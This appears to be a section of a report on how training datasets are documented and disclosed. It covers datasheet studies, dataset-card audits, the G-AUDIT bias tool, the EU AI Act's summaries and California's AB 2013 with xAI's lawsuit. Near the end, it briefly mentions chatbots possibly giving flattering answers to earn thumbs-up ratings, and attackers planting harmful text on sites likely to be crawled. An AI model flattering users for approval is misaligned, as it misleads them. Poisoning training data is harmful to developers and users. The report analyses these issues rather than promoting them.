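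Participants generally did not connect the questions with possible harm until the interviewers prompted them. Five said there were no tasks for which people should not use their dataset. Another objected to speculating about harm because people can abuse any data. Nobody can list every misuse, but a maker can still report known weaknesses, such as the missing interpreter calls in the helpline data.

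Often no single person knew all the answers. People who trained models tended not to know how the data had been collected, and only one participant asked someone else for help. Ten of the 14 participants chose streaming datasets, which keep growing, so questions about the number of records or the collection period had no fixed answer.

Participants did see practical benefits, such as finding suitable data and helping new colleagues understand them. One team had already started keeping its own short datasheets after a useful dataset became unusable because nobody had recorded its origin. Dataset makers therefore have an incentive to record information that saves their own team time, but less reason to record bias, because doing so mostly benefits users elsewhere and the people a model will affect. Gebru and colleagues add that a candid datasheet can expose a company to legal risk.

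Heger and colleagues caution that they were not evaluating datasheets themselves. They studied one company, where completing the form was optional, and gave participants the questions as a plain document without the usual advice on when to answer each one. Two of the researchers had helped write the original datasheet proposal, so hostility to the idea probably does not explain the poor results.

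### Gaps in published documentation

Hugging Face, one of the largest websites for sharing datasets and models, provides a five-section template for dataset cards. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) examined the 24,065 datasets on the site in March 2023. Only 30.9 percent had a card with any text, but these datasets accounted for 95 percent of downloads. Among the datasets with cards, 86.0 percent of the 100 most downloaded had something in every section, compared with 7.9 percent of those with no downloads.

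Even the popular cards contained little about bias. The section for social impact, biases and other limitations made up 2.1 percent of their text, compared with 36.2 percent for the general description. Five annotators also rated a random sample of 150 cards. On average, they gave the description of the dataset 2.92 out of 5 and the account of how the makers had processed the data 1.21.

In *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025, first published in 2023), Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin looked for specific facts about 100 popular datasets on four websites, including Hugging Face. The table shows how many datasets had each kind of information on their download page.

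| Information | Datasets out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Tasks for which people have already used the dataset | 95 |
| What each record represents | 92 |
| How the makers acquired the data | 53 |
| Sampling, cleaning and labelling | 39 |
| When the makers collected the data | 19 |
| Who collected the data, and their pay | 8 |
| Offensive content or biases | 3 |
| Uses to avoid | 2 |

All 50 datasets from OpenML and the UCI repository had licence information, compared with 48 percent of those from Hugging Face. Rondina and colleagues attribute such differences to whether a site includes a field for the information, so a website could probably get more dataset makers to write about bias by adding a field for it.

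*CroissantMiner* (2026) checked 602 papers about datasets for 30 kinds of information in the Croissant format. More than 90 percent of the papers covered the dataset's limitations, but fewer than 25 percent gave the collection period or explained missing data. Compared with Rondina and colleagues' results, this suggests that many dataset makers describe limitations in a paper but not on the download page. However, the two studies covered different datasets, and documentation may have improved between them.

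Other recent audits also found large gaps. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that 34.7 percent of 3,338 datasets had no README, the file that holds a dataset's card on Hugging Face. Of 1.9 million models on the site, 7.1 percent had metadata that identified their training datasets. A developer who downloads one of the other models may have no way to find the cards for its data, however good they are. *TEDI* (2025) applied 143 questions to more than 100 datasets that combine different kinds of data, and concluded that many popular ones fell short of minimum ethical standards.

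Complete documentation can still be too general. XtremeSpeech, a dataset covering four countries and four languages, has a full data statement, which *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) calls a strong example of good practice. Yet annotator agreement on its Kenyan part was only 0.13, where 0 is the level expected by chance. A developer in Nairobi who relied on the description of the whole dataset would have had no reason to expect such low agreement. Dataset makers could avoid this problem by reporting agreement for each language.

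### Information that makers cannot supply

Even diligent makers will leave some gaps, because they cannot anticipate every use of a dataset and may not recognise their own choices as sources of bias. Readers can sometimes spot such a source from the datasheet's description, even when it is not flagged as a problem. One of Boyd's participants read that every photograph contained a face and asked whether the makers had used a face detector, which could have biased the selection.

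Information about groups may also be unavailable. Makers who copy photographs or posts from the web usually cannot ask people their age or ethnicity, and guessing introduces errors. Holding such data can also be unlawful, as in Europe, where data protection law generally forbids processing information about racial or ethnic origin without an exception such as explicit consent. Totals can sometimes replace individual records. Gebru and colleagues give the example of the Enron emails, which come from a failed energy company. Nobody has demographic details for each employee, but figures exist for the workforce as a whole. A developer could use them to estimate roughly who wrote the emails, but not to compare a model's errors between groups.

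Web-scale corpora are too large to describe by reading them in full. A person reading one page a minute without stopping would need almost 700 years to read the 365 million pages in C4. Reading a sample works well for common kinds of text but poorly for rare ones. Software classed about one page in 1,300 as African American Language, so a random sample of 1,000 pages has a 46 percent chance of including no such pages. Dataset makers therefore have to use software to count languages, websites and dialects, then read samples from each category to check the software.

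### Automated audits

Participants in Heger and colleagues' study wanted software to fill in as much of the form as possible. Programs can easily count records or report missing values, which would leave dataset makers more time for questions about purpose and unsuitable uses. Extracting answers from existing papers is harder. In the most carefully checked part of the *CroissantMiner* collection, 27.7 percent of the entries had no answer in the paper, so a good program has to leave them blank. A plausible guess would be worse than a blank because users would have no reason to investigate it.

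Software can also look for problems that nobody has described. G-AUDIT, a tool from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration, examines medical datasets before anyone trains a model on them. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* (2026) gives the example of skin photographs from two clinics, only one of which specialises in cancer. The cancer clinic uses a different camera and often places a ruler beside a tumour to track its growth. A model may learn to associate rulers with cancer, which researchers call shortcut learning, and then fail on a smartphone picture without a ruler.

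Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, explain how the tool works. For each recorded attribute, such as the clinic or the patient's sex, it calculates two scores. The first, utility, measures how much the attribute reveals about the label:

utility = uncertainty about the label − uncertainty that remains after learning the attribute

Suppose each clinic supplies half the photographs, and 90 percent of the lesions from the cancer clinic are malignant, compared with 10 percent from the other. The uncertainty about whether a lesion is malignant is 1 bit. For someone who knows the clinic it is 0.47 bits, so the utility is 0.53. (G-AUDIT also adjusts for associations that arise by chance.)

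The second score, detectability, measures how well a separate model can identify the attribute from the photograph itself. An attribute can serve as a shortcut only if it is both detectable and associated with the diagnosis. Rulers would not help a model classify lesions if they were equally common in pictures of malignant and harmless ones, and a model could not use the clinic where a picture was taken if the picture showed no trace of it.

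Drenkow and colleagues tested the method on 25,331 skin photographs from a widely used collection. These are some of the results:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Patient's sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The height of an image probably indicates which camera or clinic it came from. The researchers had resized all images to the same dimensions, but a model could still predict the original height. To estimate the possible damage, they added an artificial mark that predicted cancer about as well as these attributes did, trained a model, then reversed the link between the mark and the diagnosis. In this worst case, the chance that the model ranked a malignant lesion above a harmless one fell by about 20 percentage points.

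Few dataset makers would think to warn users about image height, so an audit like this can find problems that a datasheet would miss. To test an earlier version, *Data AUDIT* (2023), researchers planted artificial marks in medical images, and the method reliably found even nearly invisible ones. ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* reports that the journal npj Digital Medicine has published the newer study.

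But G-AUDIT can only test recorded attributes, so it depends on some of the same information as a datasheet. A utility of zero for skin colour does not mean that the collection represents all skin colours well. The utility would still be zero if 99 percent of the patients had light skin, as long as malignant lesions were equally common in every group. The tool also treats the labels as correct, so it cannot tell a good proxy from a bad one. AEquity, the Mount Sinai method, solves part of this problem because it can compare possible labels. Becker's Hospital Review's *Mount Sinai AI tool detects bias in health datasets* reports that AEquity found well-known and previously overlooked biases in images, patient records and a national health survey.

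People also have to interpret the scores, which can require knowing the hospital the data came from. Drenkow and colleagues examined hospital notes labelled for stigmatising language about patients. In two of three tasks, clinical specialty was more informative about the label than the patient's race or sex. But about 95 percent of paediatric patients were Black and all obstetrics and gynaecology patients were female, so a model that used specialty as a shortcut could still treat patients differently by race or sex.

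## Public disclosure of training data: laws and company practice

Datasheets are voluntary, but two laws now require companies to publish some information about their training data. Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act and California's AB 2013 both cover the models behind chatbots. Article 10 of the AI Act sets stricter rules for the data themselves in systems that can seriously affect people's lives, but it does not require companies to publish anything.

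### Article 10 and its postponement

The AI Act classes some systems as high-risk, including many that sort job applications, score borrowers or estimate whether someone will reoffend. Under Article 10, the training and test data for such a system must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Whether the data meet these requirements depends on the system's intended purpose, including the people it will be used on. Developers must examine the data for biases that could endanger people or lead to discrimination, and take steps to reduce them.

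They must also set out what they assume the data measure and represent. A company that trains hiring software on managers' ratings would have to state that it treats those ratings as a measure of ability. Few datasheets include this information. It goes into technical documentation for regulators, which the public does not see.

The Act sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently", so regulators will have to decide whether it is enough for a small group's share of the data to match its share of the population.

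None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the AI Omnibus took effect six days earlier, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It delayed the duties until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products, according to the law firm VdA.

The Omnibus also extends the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This could help developers who could not compare groups because data protection law restricted what they could record about people.

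### The EU's public summary

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the model's training content, even if the model is open-source. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the duty with fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

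Companies must use the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The table shows its main fields and whether each could reveal a skew in language, region or source.

| Field | What the company must state | Skew it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Size | One of three ranges for each type of data; for text, the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens | None |
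| Languages | Which languages the data cover, especially official EU languages | Languages that are missing, but not those that are rare |
| Other characteristics | National, regional or demographic features, if relevant and readily available | Region, if the company answers |
| Public datasets | A name and link for each large one, and a general description of the rest | Source, and often language, because outsiders can examine the named datasets |
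| Licensed data | Whether the company has any, and whether they are text, images or something else | None |
| Other private datasets | Names if publicly known, otherwise a general description that includes languages | Source and language, roughly |
| Pages the company crawled | Dates, kinds of site, geographical and linguistic characteristics, and the top 10 percent of domain names by amount of content | Source, and partly language and region |
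| User data | Whether the company trained on them, and which services they came from | Source, roughly |
| Synthetic data | Which AI models generated them | None directly |
| Other sources | A description, for example of data that people labelled | Who the annotators were, if the company says |

The list of domain names is the most useful entry. A reader could count the addresses with Kenyan or Indian endings, though the count would have the same limitations as Al Ghussin and colleagues' audit. The list does not have to show how much text came from each site, and it leaves out the 90 percent of sites with the least content, which probably include many in small languages. Small and medium-sized companies need to list only the top 5 percent or 1,000 names, whichever is fewer.

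A company that trains on Common Crawl's archive instead of running its own crawler doesn't have to list any domains. It can name the archive as a public dataset and describe in general terms how it chose pages from it. Companies have to name only large public datasets, meaning those that make up more than 3 percent of their public data of that type. A company with 10 trillion tokens of public text could leave a collection of 250 billion tokens unnamed, and most collections in less common languages are likely to be smaller than that.

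The European Commission says that the summaries may help businesses that build on a model to assess the diversity of its data and guard against discrimination. But it decided not to require disclosure of the exact mix of sources, to protect trade secrets. Two corpora that contain the same languages could therefore have the same entry under "languages", even if one is 95 percent English and the other is 50 percent English.

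The template also leaves out some filtering. Companies must describe in general terms how they removed illegal content, for example with keyword lists or classifiers. But the template expressly exempts them from describing how they selected data to make a model more capable, so a company could use a quality filter like GPT-3's without mentioning it.

### California's AB 2013

AB 2013 has applied since 1 January 2026 to developers who make generative AI systems available to Californians. It covers systems released since the start of 2022, including free ones, and developers must post documentation on their websites before each new release or substantial modification. The current text, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)*, lists 12 things that a "high-level summary" of the datasets must cover:

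- their sources or owners, and whether the developer bought or licensed them
- how they serve the system's purpose
- roughly how many data points they contain, and what types of data or labels
- whether they include copyrighted material, personal information or aggregate consumer information
- whether the developer cleaned or modified them, and why
- when the developer collected them and first used them
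- whether the developer used synthetic data

The list does not include language, region or demographic groups, so a developer could answer every question and still leave readers unable to tell whether the data included any Bengali. The question about cleaning does cover quality filters, which the EU template leaves out, and the question about labels could reveal a proxy. The two laws therefore complement each other, but neither requires a developer to disclose whose pages a filter removed.

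The law does not define "high-level summary" or set penalties, as Crowell & Moring points out in *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026*. California would probably enforce AB 2013 through its general unfair competition law, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* in the newsletter Popular AI (2026). AB 2013 exempts systems used only for security or for flying aircraft, and systems made for national security and available only to federal agencies.

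Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the California law in December 2025. It argues that the law violates the First Amendment by compelling speech, is too vague, and takes its property by making it reveal trade secrets. California replies that the summaries are factual product information that helps people compare systems and identify possible sources of bias.

On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026), but he thought its chance of winning was too low to justify suspending the law. He also rejected the suggestion that no consumer would find the information useful, in a passage quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog.

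xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard arguments on 18 November. One of the judges asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand such information would end. The court had not ruled by 28 November, Popular AI reports, and the law remains in force. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law for now, so even a decision in California's favour would not settle whether it is constitutional.

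### Published summaries

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems together. It lists their data sources as "publicly available data, data that we partner with third parties to access", information from users, human trainers and researchers, and synthetic data. It gives the size of the datasets as "trillions of tokens". This description would fit almost any large chatbot, regardless of the mix of languages in its training data.

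The law firm Goodwin (2026) expected other developers to base their disclosures on the first ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies described their data only broadly and left out details of particular datasets, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026). xAI's summary also lists broad categories, such as public internet data and third-party material.

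OpenAI's EU summary for GPT-5.5 is dated 29 July 2026, four days before the AI Office's enforcement powers began. A newer summary, OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), states that its account of the types and quantities of data also applies to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". The Commission allows several models to share a summary if their summaries would be identical. If a company trains a model further on data that would change the summary, it must update the summary within six months, or sooner if the change is significant. Until then, someone comparing two releases may be unable to tell that the data have changed.

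AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* gives each of these summaries two letter grades. The summary for DeepSeek-V4 received two D+ grades, and the one for Microsoft's Phi-4 received a D and an F. The lab is still evaluating 16 others, including the one for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The grades are the lab's own judgement, and a low grade does not mean that the AI Office has found a breach.

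### An audit of 41 language-model releases

Developers also publish technical reports, which can be more informative than the summaries the law requires. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the reports and related documents for 41 releases from 17 families of language models against 24 requirements for information about pretraining. The average score was 8.9 out of 24, and the median was 6.

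The average combines two groups with very different scores. The 27 open-weight releases, whose developers let people download the model but gave only limited access to its data and training code, scored between 1 and 10. The other 14 were much more open about their data and code, and scored between 14 and 18. Some of this difference arises because access to data and code helped determine both the group and the score. The table shows how many releases met some of the requirements.

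| Information | Open-weight (of 27) | More open (of 14) |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the data | 23 | 14 |
| Methods of cleaning and filtering | 10 | 14 |
| How the developer acquired the data | 5 | 14 |
| Largest public datasets | 1 | 8 |
| Share of each language | 2 | 0 |
| Share of each domain, such as news or social media | 0 | 3 |
| Enough detail to rebuild the data | 0 | 14 |

Developers were therefore much readier to report how much text they had used than what was in it. But a developer scored zero whenever its documents did not fully meet a requirement, even if they disclosed something relevant, and a zero does not show that the data were skewed. The report on Meta's Llama 3.1, for example, scored zero on language because it didn't give each language's share of the data, though it described software that recognises 176 languages and gave the multilingual share as 8 percent.

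Failing to meet a disclosure requirement also matters less if outsiders can obtain the data. None of the 14 more open releases met the language requirement, but researchers could in principle rebuild their training data and count the languages themselves, which they can't do for the open-weight models.

A developer could get full marks and still leave out many languages, because it needs to list only those that make up at least 1 percent of the documents. If its corpus had the same language mix as the March 2026 Common Crawl archive, it could pass without listing Arabic or Tamil.

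### Less detail in later releases

Islam and Zaman also compared 24 pairs of successive releases within families. Scores fell in 11 pairs, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. DeepSeek's first three releases in the audit scored 6, and the next three scored 5, 4 and 3.

Meta disclosed less about the training data for later Llama models than for the first, which can make bias harder to study. For the first model, it published the full mix, including 67 percent from Common Crawl and 15 percent from C4, so outsiders could find published audits of much of the raw material. For Llama 2, Meta described the data only as a new mix of publicly available sources. For Llama 3.1, it gave shares for broad categories, such as general knowledge and code, without naming the sources.

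Llama's score fell from 10 to 6 and then rose to 8. The rise came from better descriptions of data processing and hardware, but Llama 3.1 lost the point Llama 2 had earned for reporting languages. A company can score higher on this measure while revealing less about whose text it used.

The figures do not prove that companies are deliberately hiding more. Islam and Zaman credited an earlier description only if the developer stated that it still applied, so an unchanged practice could count as a loss of disclosure. Some pairs compared branches of a model family rather than a model and its direct successor. Nearly every model needed a technical report to be included, which probably favours better-documented models. ChatGPT drafted the scores and both researchers checked them, but the second checker could see the first's decisions.

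The audit leaves out closed models, which people can use but not download. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford-led project, scores companies on 100 indicators and covers many developers of closed models. Islam and Zaman, who took their 24 requirements from the index, note that transparency improved in the 2024 edition but declined again in the 2025 edition, with persistent gaps in information about data. The average score fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 between the two editions. Part of the fall may reflect changes in the indicators and the companies covered, so it does not by itself show that each company became more secretive.

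### Reasons for silence

xAI says that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It also argues that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. That is plausible for a little-known archive, which a competitor could license too. It is harder to see what a rival would gain from learning that 0.3 percent of a corpus was in Hindi.

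CAIDP supports the law, and its *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* objects to xAI's trade-secret claim because xAI obtained much of the material from others. California adds that xAI has not identified any specific trade secret it would have to publish. A company might reply that the secret is its selection of material, not the material itself. This argument is better, but it is a stronger reason to withhold the exact selection than to withhold a rough breakdown by language or region.

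Copyright gives companies another reason to disclose little about their training data, because an author who learns that a company trained on a particular archive has evidence for a lawsuit. In December 2025, a lawyer for OpenAI, which The New York Times is suing, urged California legislators not to make developers tell copyright holders whether their works were in the training data. He argued that companies were increasingly working with copyright holders (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency*, 2025). But rights holders without such a deal need to know whether a company used their work, and users have an interest in knowing what is in the data, even if the company paid for it.

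Companies also cite safety as a reason for withholding details of their training data. OpenAI did so in 2023, along with competition, when it released GPT-4 without describing how it had built the dataset. A detailed list of sources could help an attacker plant harmful text on a site that a developer was likely to crawl again. Totals by language or region would help the attacker much less, so safety is not a strong reason to withhold them.

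*xAI v. Bonta*, the Knight Institute's summary of its July 2026 brief in the case, argues that large technology companies control what the public can learn about their systems and that transparency laws can loosen this control. The institute, a free-speech organisation, believes the First Amendment should leave governments room to require accurate information about commercial products.

Developers could also give some information to independent auditors instead of the public. An auditor could confirm how much of a corpus is in each language without publishing its sources, which would address much of the concern about trade secrets. However, in Islam and Zaman's audit, no release met the requirement to name an independent organisation with direct access to the training data.

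### Which sources of bias the disclosures can reveal

Sampling problems are the easiest to detect in this way. A developer in Dhaka could learn from a good EU summary that a model's data included no Bengali, or that its crawled pages came overwhelmingly from American and European sites. The summary is much less likely to show that a language is present but rare, because companies don't have to give each language's share of the data. If the template required these shares, companies that already run language detectors on their data could add them with little work, though the figures would be only as accurate as the detectors.

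Developers' assumptions are harder to find. In answering California's questions about cleaning, a company could reveal that it filtered pages for quality, and a candid company might name the texts it used as examples of good writing. But a company could also answer "we removed low-quality content" without explaining what it counted as low quality or whose writing it discarded.

The disclosures reveal least about proxy metrics. Under either law, a company might have to say that it trained a chatbot on user feedback, and outsiders would then learn that it used approval as one measure of a good answer. But neither law would have required OpenAI to say how much weight it gave to thumbs-up ratings in April 2025, or whether flattering answers received more of them.

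Both laws also leave out most of the systems in which proxies have done the clearest harm, such as the hospital algorithm and COMPAS, because these were neither generative systems nor general-purpose models. Article 10 could require the maker of a tool like COMPAS to state that it uses re-arrest as a proxy for reoffending, and to check the data for bias. Those requirements will not apply until December 2027, and Article 10 will not give defendants scored by the tool a right to see the maker's statement.
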